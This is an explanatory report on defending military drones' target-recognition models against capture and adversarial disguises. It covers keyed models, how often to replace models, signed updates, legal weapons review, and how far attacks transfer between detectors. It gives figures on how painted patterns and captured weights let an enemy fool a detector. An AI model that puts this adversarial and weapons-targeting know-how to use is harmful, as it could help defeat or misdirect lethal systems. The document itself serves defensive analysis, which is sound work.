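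An enemy who can read the working memory may be able to recover the key directly. Taran and colleagues concede that an attacker who sees the output of the secret step can easily find the key. With the block shuffle, one block whose 48 values all differ would be enough, because the enemy could compare the block before and after the shuffle and see where each value went. Shuffling inside a protected part of the processor would not prevent this if the shuffled picture then went to a graphics processor outside the protected part.

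The enemy could also train a bypass and use the stored weights without the key. The army would therefore have to protect the weights as well as the key, although the key was supposed to make protecting the weights unnecessary.

Once the enemy has both the key and the weights, a keyed model is probably as weak as any other model with ordinary training. Using the bypass in place of the secret step, Rusu and colleagues could make their own classifier misclassify every picture, so the key was its only defence. An army that wanted some protection after losing a key would also need adversarial training.

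### One key for the fleet, the drone or the mission

Carlini and colleagues say that a secret must be easy to replace. AprilPyone and Kiya say that their key meets this condition because the owner can change it by retraining the model. For an army, that is the same work as replacing the weights of a model that has no key.

How much of this work a capture causes depends on how many drones share the key:

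| One key for | What a fully readable wreck gives the enemy | What the army has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet | The key and weights of every drone | Train one new model and reload every drone |
| Each drone | The key and weights of that drone, and a substitute for attacking the others | Train and test a model for every drone before use |
| Each mission | The key of a mission that is over | With the block shuffle, train a new model before every flight |

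A single key for the whole fleet may still be worth having if it delays the enemy until the next model is ready, but ordinary encryption might be worth having for the same reason.

Giving each drone its own key limits the loss when one is captured. Taran and colleagues suggested this for self-driving cars, and it is also the best-tested arrangement. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, took a large network that others had trained on millions of photographs and trained it further on pictures shuffled with one device's key. It classified 83.40 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 85.10 per cent for a network without a key. When they designed an attack on a second model with a different key, the first model still scored 81.45 per cent against it.

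That attack closely resembles what an enemy could do with one captured drone, which would contain a related model with a different key. The result is encouraging, but the attack could change each pixel by only about 1.6 per cent of its range, and MaungMaung and colleagues leave patches for future work. An enemy would also capture more than one drone. When Rusu and colleagues attacked their own classifier by combining attacks from ten models with other keys, its accuracy fell to 75.64 per cent.

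Training one of MaungMaung and colleagues' models took about 900 minutes on four high-end graphics processors, or 60 processor-hours. Training a separate model for each of the 10,000 Hornets that Ukraine reportedly used in three months would take 600,000 processor-hours, or about 275 processors running continuously for those three months. A state could afford that, and a drone's smaller network should need less. Testing 10,000 different models would be harder, since each might make its own mistakes, which could kill someone.

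MaungMaung and colleagues also tried a shortcut that adjusts only about 1.6 per cent of the network's weights and takes 20 processor-hours. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed close to 80 per cent. Against attacks designed on a model with a different key, accuracy fell to 51.56 per cent with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, 7.62 per cent with 8 by 8 and 0.73 per cent with 16 by 16. The researchers suspect that the partly adjusted network did not fully adapt to the shuffle. If so, the models made this way shared many weaknesses despite having different keys. An army would have to check that models with different keys really differ. Making models differ is also the purpose of the keys in Sitatapatra.

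Changing the key for each mission would come closest to the way a cipher is used. *Keyed Chaotic Dynamics for Privacy-Preserving Neural Inference* (2025) recommends such short-lived keys for a scheme that scrambles the data passing through a network, because anyone who gets the key can reverse the scrambling. But that scheme protects data privacy and isn't meant to resist disguises.

*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes a key that reorders and rescales the channels inside a network, to make it harder for an attacker to find which stored numbers to corrupt. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10<sup>89</sup> possible orders, though the paper does "not claim cryptographic secrecy". An army could change such a key without retraining the network, because matching changes in the next layer keep its answers the same. Since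 the answers stay the same, paint that fooled the drone under the old key would still fool it under the new one.

A new key stops the paint from working only if it changes how the model responds to pictures, and in the block shuffle that takes retraining. An army could try to avoid retraining for each new key by training one network to work with any key, changing the shuffle throughout training and giving the network the key along with each picture. But the enemy would then capture a network that works with every key, and could search for paint that fools it under most of them, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random choices. A new key would protect the next flight only if paint designed for many known keys usually failed under the new one. None of these papers demonstrates such a network.

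If someone built one, its keys would be easier to manage than a cipher's. Two signals posts need the same key to understand each other, but a drone recognising a truck doesn't have to share its key with anyone. It could generate a random key at take-off and erase it after a crash, so there would be no key lists to print, mail or sell.

For now, any scheme in which crews load keys would need a check before launch that the key is correct. A cipher machine with the wrong key produces obvious nonsense, but Rusu and colleagues' classifier still got about 30 per cent of pictures right on average with wrong keys. A drone with the wrong key might therefore appear to work while misidentifying most of what it sees.

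## How fast must models change to outrun an enemy who captures them?

An army can stay ahead of an enemy who captures its models if it replaces each one before the enemy fields a working countermeasure. If countermeasures to models take as long as Ukrainian examiners say theirs do, a new model every four months would be fast enough. That is much slower than the weekly software updates Ukraine is known for. But the new model must not share the old one's weaknesses, and it must be installed on the drones before they fly.

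### A simple timing model

Suppose each version of a model serves for r months. The enemy captures a readable copy c months after the version first flies, and fields a countermeasure x months after that, so x is the exploitation time. The countermeasure then works for the rest of the version's life. The countered share of that life is

1 − (c + x)/r,

or zero if the result is negative, because the army has then retired the version before the countermeasure arrives.

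With r = 3 and c = 0.5, the countered share is zero if exploitation takes the enemy five months. If it takes one month, the countermeasure arrives halfway through the version's life, so the countered share is half. The table keeps c at half a month and varies r and the exploitation time.

| Exploitation time | New model every month | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
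| 1 month | 0% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 42% | 71% |
| 5 months | 0% | 0% | 8% | 54% |

Once r is shorter than c + x, changing the model more often gives no further protection against capture. If c + x is five months, a model that changes every month is no safer than one that changes every five, and it takes five times as much testing. However, the army doesn't know x.

The army can partly control c and x by protecting the hardware. At the rate in the earlier Hornet example, Russia would get a readable drone about every nine days, so c would be 0.3 months. CSIS reports that adversaries can copy hardware designs within weeks and that encrypting the onboard software slows them down considerably, but it gives no figure for the delay.

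The formula assumes that the countermeasure stops every attack and reaches every truck on the same day. In practice, it would spread over weeks and stop only some attacks, so the loss would build up more slowly. The formula also assumes that the enemy must start over with each new version, which is much more doubtful.

### What the Ukrainian examiners' figures mean for models

The researchers who dismantle Russian weapons for Ukraine's defence ministry told the Kyiv Independent that Russia can introduce further modifications after two or three months, while an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six. They called the time before a response is ready a "window of opportunity" for Russia. Using these figures directly in the formula gives a countered share of zero, even if Ukraine recovers a drone on the first day.

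However, two or three months is the time between modifications, and a modification doesn't usually replace earlier ones. The researchers had evidence in 2025 that Russia was trying out jet engines and modems that relay signals from drone to drone, and about half a year later both appeared in large numbers. When Russia then adds a new navigation sensor, the drone keeps its jet engine, so an interceptor fast enough to catch it remains useful. A new AI model, by contrast, completely replaces the old one, at least in theory.

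These are also mostly hardware changes, which take time on both sides because Russia has to build engines and Ukraine has to build interceptors. But an army can copy a model onto thousands of drones without a factory, and the enemy may need only paint to counter it. Both r and x could therefore be much shorter for models. Nobody has published an exploitation time for a captured model, so relying on four to six months would be risky.

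The lesson that carries over best is that Russia introduces another modification while Ukraine is still working on the last one. According to the researchers, Russia does this when it sees its drones becoming less effective. An army that waits for its hit rate to fall before training a new model will spend the whole training period with a model the enemy can beat. Maria Berlinska, who heads the Ukrainian training project Victory Drones, made a similar argument about technology in general. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, she called for engineering forecasts that identify Russian developments six months to a year ahead.

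Suppose the enemy fields the countermeasure after 5.5 months and the army takes two weeks to notice it. If a tested successor is ready and takes another two weeks to load, the old version is countered for one of its 6.5 months in service, or 15 per cent. If the army must first spend two months training and testing a successor, the old version is countered for three months out of 8.5, or 35 per cent. Keeping a successor in reserve also hides it from the enemy until it flies, unlike releasing versions on a fixed timetable.

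### From battlefield video to a new model

Ukraine began retraining models because Russian forces had moved, not because of capture. In 2022 a group of volunteers, later the defence ministry's Avengers team, trained models to spot Russian vehicles using footage they had collected and labelled from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, traffic on those roads stopped and the models became much less useful, according to CSIS. The team moved to drone footage, where vehicles appear at many more angles and sizes.

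Most of the footage now comes through DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. People label the vehicles in each frame under common rules on such things as resolution and season. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes the resulting platform, Avengers Labs, which has 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. The ministry keeps adding frames, and can draw on the more than 100,000 drone video streams that a detection system trained on the same data processes each month.

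A drone maker can ask for frames that match its own product, for example in altitude and camera type, and train its model on them inside the ministry's protected environment. It can take the trained model away, but the frames stay with the ministry. ArmyInform's *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said developers can train there without direct access to sensitive databases.

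This arrangement slows companies' response to new disguises. Livingstone (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry delays releasing the data so as not to endanger soldiers. The length of the delay is not public. If it were a month, a disguise that first appeared today could not enter a company's training data through the platform for a month, however quickly the company could retrain.

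By late September 2026, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on the Avengers Labs platform and three of the resulting products were in combat use, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on images of aerial targets, including thermal images, for developers of interceptor drones. More than 100 companies have access to it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. These figures don't show how often the companies replace a model that is already flying.

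Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also has an AI centre, A1, which it set up with British support to turn battlefield experience into working technology faster. The ministry's *Defense AI Center “A1”* lists the centre's work as processing data, building simulations for testing new software, and making tools that units can use immediately. The ministry does not say how long the whole process takes, from the first sighting of something new to a drone that recognises it.

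### How often do the guidance models change?

David Petraeus, a retired US general and former CIA director, gave the best-known figure for Ukraine's update speed in an April 2026 interview with World at Stake. He said Ukraine updates software in less than a week and hardware every few weeks, according to Ma (2026), in *Ukraine will have the most important defense industrial base*. *The Future of War*, a podcast summary from the British defence institute RUSI, also reports weekly software updates. But Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan put the interval at two weeks in a Foreign Affairs essay, according to Hvylya's *Ukraine Updates Drone Software Every Two Weeks*.

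None of these accounts explains which software changes or how Petraeus arrived at the figure, and those gaps matter more here than the difference between one week and two. A drone has several kinds of software. Radio software might get new frequencies to avoid a jammer, and navigation software might get new satellite images to compare with the ground below. Neither update would change the drone's ability to recognise a truck, so a paint scheme that defeats it would still work. The defence ministry lists guidance and navigation without satellites as separate uses of AI.

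If guidance models changed every week, r would be about 0.25 months, and the army would usually retire a version before the enemy captured a readable copy. No public source supports using that value for r.

The clearest figure a maker has given for part of this process comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates all the stations remotely. For an attack drone, a week is closer to a minimum than a typical time, because Zvook's stations stay on Ukrainian territory with a working connection, and a false alarm is much less serious than a drone attacking the wrong vehicle.

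Installing an update is faster still. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* reports that updates to The Fourth Law's guidance module take minutes, and Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* adds that the module can receive them by radio. Both accounts seem to rest on the company's own description. Training need not take long either. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) describes a Ukrainian hobbyist with no team or budget who used only free tools to build two working models that recognise targets in FPV video.

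If collecting pictures takes a week and loading takes minutes, the slow steps are probably labelling, testing and getting the new version to every unit. No public figures exist for these steps. CSIS says that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their recognition models to deal with new decoys and camouflage, and Bondar reports that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers retrain theirs continuously, but neither gives an interval.

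### The precedent in electronic warfare

Air forces have faced a similar problem for decades. A combat aircraft carries a receiver that measures the frequency, pulse length and pulse interval of each radar signal and looks for a match in a stored library. If the signal matches the radar of a particular missile system, the receiver warns the pilot and the aircraft's jammer can use the technique listed for that radar.

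When the enemy introduces a new radar, or operates an old one in a new way, the library has no matching entry. The aircraft may then report an unknown signal or, worse, mistake it for something harmless. Specialists record the new signal, write an entry, test it against simulated signals in a laboratory, and send the revised library to the squadrons, where ground crews load it. Air forces update their libraries on a regular schedule and have faster procedures for emergencies.

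This is good evidence that armed forces can quickly update the data inside a weapon without rebuilding it. Opposing armies respond by keeping some radar modes unused in peacetime, so that nobody can record them and add them to a library before a war. A reserve model that has been trained and tested but not yet flown would serve the same purpose.

But a retrained model needs more testing than an updated library. Because a library is a list, engineers can add an entry for one radar without changing the others, and they mainly have to check that the new entry doesn't clash with similar ones. Retraining a neural network to recognise striped trucks changes weights throughout the network and may change how it responds to vehicles without stripes, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

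An enemy who captures an aircraft's radar library learns which of their own radars the aircraft can recognise, and can switch to a mode that isn't listed. Adding that mode to the next library closes the gap, but a new model may still have the weakness that the enemy found in the last one.

### When the new model has the old weakness

Attacks often transfer between models, so a countermeasure designed for one version may still work on the next. Let t be the share of its effect that survives. While the army flies a new version that the enemy has not yet countered, the old countermeasure keeps working at strength t. If c + x is no greater than r, the average effect over the version's life, as a share of the full effect, is

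1 − (1 − t)(c + x)/r.

With r = 3, c = 0.5 and x = 1, the simple formula gave an average of one half. If half of the effect carries over, the average rises to three quarters.

Carry-over is more serious for an army that seemed safe. If the enemy needs five months to develop a countermeasure and the army replaces its model every three, the simple formula gives zero. With carry-over, the enemy always has a countermeasure to some earlier version, so the average settles at about t, assuming that the same share carries over from versions further back. Suppose a paint scheme defeats 60 per cent of attacks by the version it was designed for, and half of that effect carries over. Every later version loses 30 per cent of its attacks from its first day, and replacing the model weekly wouldn't help.

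Shared training data is a likely cause of carry-over. If the Ukrainian ministry added 100,000 frames to its 5 million over three months, 98 per cent of the collection would be unchanged. Companies train small models on selected parts of the collection, so a developer could choose a different part for the next version. But when the RAND researchers split their data among reserve models, the benefit was small and each model was weaker.

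Before an army releases a new version, it can test whether disguises designed against the old model also fool the new one. It has the old model's weights, just as the enemy does after a capture, so its testers can design these disguises themselves. If the disguises still work, the developers can add them to the training pictures and train again. The enemy may find a disguise that the testers missed, so passing this test doesn't prove that the new version is safe. Failing it is a good reason not to release the version, because the army would pay for testing and distribution and get little protection in return.

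Footage from the front can help retrain the model if somebody notices the new disguise. Frames of trucks in zebra paint, for example, show what the enemy is doing, but they also give the enemy some influence over the training data. If annotators label convincing decoys as real tanks, the next model will learn to attack decoys.

### Getting the new version to the drones

A version stays in use until the last drone carrying it has flown, which may be long after the developers release its successor. Suppose an army replaces its model every three months, and the enemy needs 4.5 months from a version's first flight to field a countermeasure. Each replacement is released before the enemy can counter the old version. But a drone that left the factory in the old version's last week and then spent two months in a crate will fly about five months after that version's first flight, when the enemy has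 already fielded the countermeasure.

Loading takes little work in comparison. At five minutes each, updating 10,000 drones would take about 830 hours, which 100 crews could do in a little over a day's work. Finding and unpacking the drones is harder. Someone has to know which version is in which crate, and the crew has to open the crate, power up the drone and connect it. Even a drone that can receive updates by radio has to be switched on first. Loading the current model during preparation for every flight would help, because crews have to handle the drone then anyway. They would need the latest version at the launch site, where the connection is often poor.

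An enemy could also attack the route that updates take. A false update might do far more damage than disguising vehicles with paint, for instance by making the drones ignore every vehicle or attack the wrong ones. Digital signatures are a good defence against this. The developer signs each update with a private key that it never sends into the field. The drone carries only a public key, which lets it check a signature but not create one. This satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because an enemy who reads everything on a captured drone still can't sign a false update.

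Signatures alone don't prevent the enemy from loading a genuine but outdated version whose weaknesses it knows. The drone should therefore refuse any version with a lower number than the one it has. If a new model works badly, crews may need to return to an older one, which the developer can allow by signing the old model again under a higher number.

Signatures don't keep the new model secret either. If the enemy copies the update from a laptop at the front or from a supplier's server, it has the model before any drone has crashed, and c falls to zero. A captured drone can do similar harm if it still receives updates by radio. If all drones share one decryption key, the enemy can use the captured drone's key to read every new model as the army issues it. The army can prevent this by giving each drone its own key and cutting off drones that fail to return. This is simple for one-way attack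 drones, since the army can remove each one from the update list at take-off.

### Testing each version

An army that replaces its models more often has more chances to release a bad one. Retraining a detector to recognise trucks painted in black and white stripes could also make the weapon more likely to attack a striped road barrier or a delivery van with a bold pattern. Testers would miss this if they checked only whether the new version finds striped trucks.

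Ukraine's Avengers team tests its models on a separate set of pictures that aren't in the training data. For a particular Russian tank, the set shows it in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and under an anti-drone net, according to CSIS. This helps the team measure a model's false alarm rate. The set has to keep growing too, or it will test models only against old disguises. If developers repeatedly pick the version that scores best on the same pictures, the score also becomes a less reliable guide to how the model will do in the field.

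Rare and terrible mistakes require many pictures. Suppose the army wants to be 95 per cent confident that a model mistakes an ambulance for a truck less than once in 1,000 times. Even a model that makes no mistakes has to pass n tests, where

0.999<sup>n</sup> = 0.05,

which gives about 3,000 varied pictures of ambulances. A computer can run through them in minutes, so an army could repeat this test for every version once it has the pictures. Test flights are much slower, and some mistakes appear only in flight, when the camera shakes and the light changes. Simulations like those that A1 is building can cover part of the difference.

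Even if tests take a month, an army can release a new version every week by testing four at once. But each version is then a month old when it reaches the front, so it has not been trained on a disguise that first appeared two weeks earlier.

### Does each update need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review new weapons. Ukraine and Russia are both parties, while the United States is not and reviews its weapons under its own rules. The article dates from 1977 and doesn't mention software, so it doesn't specify how much retraining makes a model a new weapon. White raises this question about captured models, but it also applies to an army's updates to its own models.

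The answer should depend on what the update changes. Teaching a model to recognise the same trucks in new paint doesn't change the weapon's purpose, so a review could reasonably approve such updates in advance if it covered the retraining process and the tests each version must pass. But if an update added infantry to the target list, the drone would have to deal with soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, and the original reviewers may never have considered whether it could.

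US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for autonomous weapons, which it defines, in CSIS's summary, as systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Such weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive also requires new tests after changes to a weapon's software, to check that its safety features still work. An update to a drone that searches an area by itself could therefore need more scrutiny than the same update to a drone whose operator picks the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the American definition is still tied to the weapon itself and should extend to the software that selects targets and directs force. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, more updates might come under the directive, including some to software that never leaves a ground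 station.

Review could easily become the slowest step. Petraeus and Flanagan contrast Ukraine's two-week software cycle with the 15 to 20 months that NATO takes to revise its doctrine. Doctrine isn't software, but if an army took that long to approve each new model and the enemy had a countermeasure after 5.5 months, the enemy could counter each version for 63 to 73 per cent of its life. Skipping the review would be a poor way to save time, because an update that makes drones attack ambulances would reach the whole fleet as quickly as one that fixes a weakness. The army can do most of the legal work before the first capture by agreeing which changes need only the standard tests and which must go back to the lawyers.

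## Does it help to field many different models?

Fielding several different models at once limits how many drones each capture affects, provided that a disguise that defeats one model usually fails against the others. In published tests, attacks designed on one detector fooled a different one between 4 and 87 per cent of the time, so an army would have to measure the rate for its own models before relying on this protection. Replacing a model, by contrast, limits how long a capture helps the enemy.

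### One model in every drone

A fleet that carries a single model has the same weakness as a monoculture. When a field is planted with a single variety of crop, one disease can ruin all of it.

Suppose an army divides its drones equally among K models. The enemy captures one model and designs paint that always defeats it. In the replacement formula, t was the share of a countermeasure's effect that carried over to the next version. Here it is the chance that the paint also defeats another model in service at the same time. The expected share of the fleet that the paint defeats is

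1/K + (1 − 1/K)t.

| Number of models | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| 10 | 28% | 55% | 82% |

The share never falls below t, no matter how many models the army fields. The army protects more of its fleet with two models that rarely share a weakness than with ten that usually do.

Sending drones with different models at the same target can also reduce the chance that they all fail. CSIS reports that drones with autonomous navigation often need only one or two attempts per target, instead of eight or nine. Suppose the army has five models, t is 0.2, and it sends two drones at a painted truck. If both carry the same model, they both fail 36 per cent of the time. If they carry different models, both fail only about 10 per cent of the time, assuming the paint's success against one uncaptured model is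 independent of its success against another. That figure rises to 20 per cent if the paint works on either all the uncaptured models or none of them.

Mixing models makes things worse when the enemy wants to attract drones, for example to an ambulance, because a single misled drone is enough to hit it. If the marking transfers to each model independently, the chance that it misleads at least one of the two drones rises from 36 per cent when both run the same model to 62 per cent when they run different ones.

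### How often do attacks transfer?

The answer depends on the attacker's method as well as on which model is captured and which is attacked. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to fool a common classifier called ResNet-50, changing no pixel by more than about 6 per cent of its range. They then tested the altered photographs on seven other networks. Three were, like ResNet-50, convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local patterns. The other four were vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and compare them with one another.

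| Network under attack | Success of a basic repeated-step attack | Success of an attack designed to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Other convolutional networks | 18–37% | 82–85% |
| Vision transformers | 8–16% | 46–73% |

An army that tested its models with the basic attack might conclude that t between a convolutional network and a transformer was about 0.1. Against a better attacker, t could be 0.6.

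Tests on detectors are closer to what a drone does. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied patterned clothing that hides people from roadside cameras. Some of the patterns were designed on YOLO, a family of fast detectors that includes the YOLOv5 reported in Russian drones. Patterns designed on one member of the family fooled other members up to 87 per cent of the time. They fooled Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies each one, only 4 to 30 per cent of the time. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports a smaller gap. In one of its scenarios, attacks succeeded 47 to 50 per cent of the time between two versions of YOLO, and 26 to 31 per cent of the time from YOLO to EfficientDet, a detector with a different design.

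Other researchers found that changing the architecture gave little protection. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches transferred strongly between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) cites an earlier finding that patches designed on YOLO could fool Faster R-CNN.

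*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on 48 detectors in a simulator, where the weather, distance and viewing angle could be kept the same. The strongest attack on vehicle detection had a success rate above 70 per cent, while some others stayed below 20 per cent. Most attacks worked poorly against the newest detectors, which the researchers attribute to attack methods lagging behind. But some detectors were much easier to fool than others, and the most accurate were not necessarily the hardest to fool. An army that adds models only to have more of them may therefore add weak ones.

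An enemy that captures one model has trouble knowing in advance whether paint that fools that model will also fool the others. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites research by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given altered picture would fool an unseen model. The army owns every model in the fleet, so it can design a pattern on one and test it on all the others, whereas the enemy has to paint a truck and see whether it survives.

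### Making models differ

Changing the architecture is the best-tested way to lower transfer, though the results conflict. Training on separate data seems weaker on its own, since the RAND researchers got only a small benefit from their reserve models.

Different models can be vulnerable to the same attacks if they were built from the same starting model. *RAID* (2025) tested programs that distinguish AI-generated pictures from photographs. Attacks designed on one program built on CLIP, a public vision model, also worked well against the others built on it. Attacks designed on two programs of other kinds succeeded against the rest at most 34.5 and 18.5 per cent of the time, respectively. Two drone makers that start from the same public detector may have a similar problem, even if each then trains it on its own pictures.

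Adversarial training can also make models more alike. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs this way and tested a selection of them against each other and against ordinary versions. The adversarially trained models classified 48 per cent of pictures correctly when the attack was built using an ordinary model, but only 13 per cent when it was built using another adversarially trained one. The researchers think the training leads different networks to rely on similar features. Their attack allowed changes twice as large as RobustBench's limit, so the effect may be smaller for subtler attacks. Still, an army that trains every model this way could make its models more alike even as it strengthens each one.

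Giving drones different sensors is probably the most dependable way to make them differ. If some drones find targets with thermal cameras and others with daytime cameras, the enemy needs insulating covers as well as paint, although it can use both on the same truck.

### Sitatapatra's keys

Sitatapatra, the 2019 system by Shumailov and colleagues, uses a key to make networks with the same architecture differ. Each layer of a convolutional network produces many small maps, called channels, that show how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the picture. Sitatapatra adds two parts after each layer. A "guard" strengthens some channels and weakens others, using random constants that depend on the key. A "detector" works like the Taboo Trap and raises an alarm if any value x in the maps breaks a rule set by the key, such as

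2x² + 3x + 5 < 6.

A value of 0.1 gives 5.32 and passes, while 0.5 gives 7 and raises the alarm.

This work is the source of the earlier figures for transfer between two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The table compares those figures with the figures for two networks that had different Sitatapatra keys. In each case, the attacker designed the pictures on the first network and used them on the second.

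| Attack | Accuracy without keys | Accuracy with different keys | Alarm rate with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, small changes | 50.2% | 59.4% | 1.2% |
| Stronger attack with larger changes | 15.0% | 20.6% | 95.5% |
| DeepFool, a search for the smallest changes | 88.2% | 77.3% | 7.6% |

The keys raised accuracy by 9 and 6 percentage points against the first two attacks. Accuracy against DeepFool fell, though the comparison is uneven because DeepFool made larger changes to fool the keyed network. Shumailov and colleagues write that this network can detect more than 95 per cent of all adversarial samples, but their results show a rate that high only for the stronger attack. Most of the protection against that attack comes from the alarm, which, like the Taboo Trap's, is of limited use on a drone that has lost its link.

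Some keys are also too similar to be useful. Changing 3x to 4x in the rule above gives a second key, and attacks designed on a network with the second key worked almost as well on a network with the first. The values in these maps can't be negative, so the first rule limits them to about 0.28 and the second to about 0.22. Two networks with such similar limits could be expected to share weaknesses.

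The system adds only 0.6 to 7.5 per cent to the computing needed to run a network, which a cheap drone could probably handle. But each key needs its own training run. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a mass-market maker could divide its devices into perhaps several dozen families, as some makers of pay-television smartcards did, and train a network for each. They think a separate key for every cheap unit would be impractical.

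The keys could also help identify which network an attacker had studied. With four possible keys, a classifier that examined the altered pictures identified the right key 72 per cent of the time for the fast gradient sign method and 40 per cent of the time for a mixture of attacks, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Nobody seems to have tried this on paint, but if it worked on photographs of painted trucks, an army could learn which of its models the enemy had captured and replace that one first.

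### Why independent teams make the same mistakes

Hiring separate teams may not be enough to produce models with unrelated weaknesses. Software engineers once hoped to get programs with unrelated faults from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They ran each program on the same million random cases. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

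The students had not copied one another. Some made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. For a detector, the hard part might be a truck under a net or one seen from an unusual angle. The experiment's cases were random, but an enemy can deliberately choose hard ones.

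*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The 48 programs that passed the entry test were written in three programming languages by five coding tools running many different language models. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with a predicted 115. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131.

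One very bad program inflates that improvement, because it caused more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting is good at overruling one bad version, but it can't correct a mistake that most versions share. Drones in a fleet also don't normally vote, since each acts on its own model.

### What the enemy gains from more captures

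Having to fool several captured models with a single coat of paint on a truck does little to limit an enemy. Wang and colleagues also designed attacks on four convolutional networks at once, and the altered pictures fooled each network more than 99 per cent of the time. The pictures also fooled the four transformers, which the attack had not used, 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 23 per cent when the researchers used the same basic method on ResNet-50 alone.

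If those figures applied to a fleet of five models, the first capture would expose 38 per cent of the drones, and the fourth would bring the total to 91 per cent. Paint would probably do worse, because it has to work from many angles and can't change every pixel.

The army does gain time. In the earlier Hornet example, the enemy recovered a readable drone about every nine days. If each is equally likely to carry any of five models, the average number it needs to collect all five is

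5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 11.4.

That takes about 103 days. With hardware protection that works nine times out of ten, it takes almost three years, unless opening the first drone makes the next ones easier to open. The army could replace its models many times before then.

### How different are Ukraine's models?

Ukraine's many makers of guidance modules give it some unplanned variety. CSIS describes the country's progress towards autonomy as organic, shaped more by competition and shortages than by a formal strategy. But the number of drone types is a poor guide to the number of models, because Ukrainian companies build modules that fit many platforms, from small FPV drones to gun turrets on ground vehicles. Capturing one drone may therefore expose several other weapons.

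The makers also have reasons to produce similar models. Many train on pictures shared by the defence ministry, and their preference for small models narrows the choice of architecture. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers also save time and money by using open-source software and existing vision models. Nobody has published a measurement of how well attacks transfer between Ukrainian modules, so it is unclear whether the makers' models are independent or effectively the same.

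Companies already train their models inside the ministry's protected environment, so the ministry could ask for a copy of each finished model, design disguises on it and test them on the rest. It might then buy more of a slightly weaker model that resists disguises designed on the others. Sharing the data would still make sense, because every company needs good pictures, but the ministry could encourage companies to use different architectures and starting models.

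If every module uses the same computer, fielding different models does little to stop an enemy from reading the memory. Once the enemy has learned to open one module, it can probably open the others, even if their models have nothing in common.

### What variety costs

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N independent versions of a program used to cost around N times as much as one, and that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing them. A detector also needs labelled pictures and flight tests, and cheaper code does little to reduce the cost of those. Teams can save money by sharing the pictures, but their models may then learn the same weaknesses. Each model still needs its own flight tests, because it makes its own mistakes.

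The effect on crews and spare parts depends on how much the modules differ physically. According to CSIS, crews can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, so learning a second module should not take long. If the modules share a connector and controls, they need few extra spares. Differences in how the modules behave are harder to manage. CSIS gives an average target-recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres with earlier systems. If a crew used to the longer range had to use a module with a shorter one, more attacks would fail, especially if jamming cut the link before the module could lock on.

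The army may also have to accept a lower average hit rate, since only one model can be the best. Suppose the best model hits 75 times in 100 and a mixture of five averages 68. If the enemy paints a share w of its trucks with a pattern that always defeats the best model, the two fleets do equally well when

75 × (1 − w) = 68 × (1 − sw),

where s is the share of the mixed fleet that the paint defeats. With t at 0.2, s is 0.36 and the mixture does better once about 14 per cent of the trucks wear the paint. With t at 0.8, that rises to about 39 per cent.

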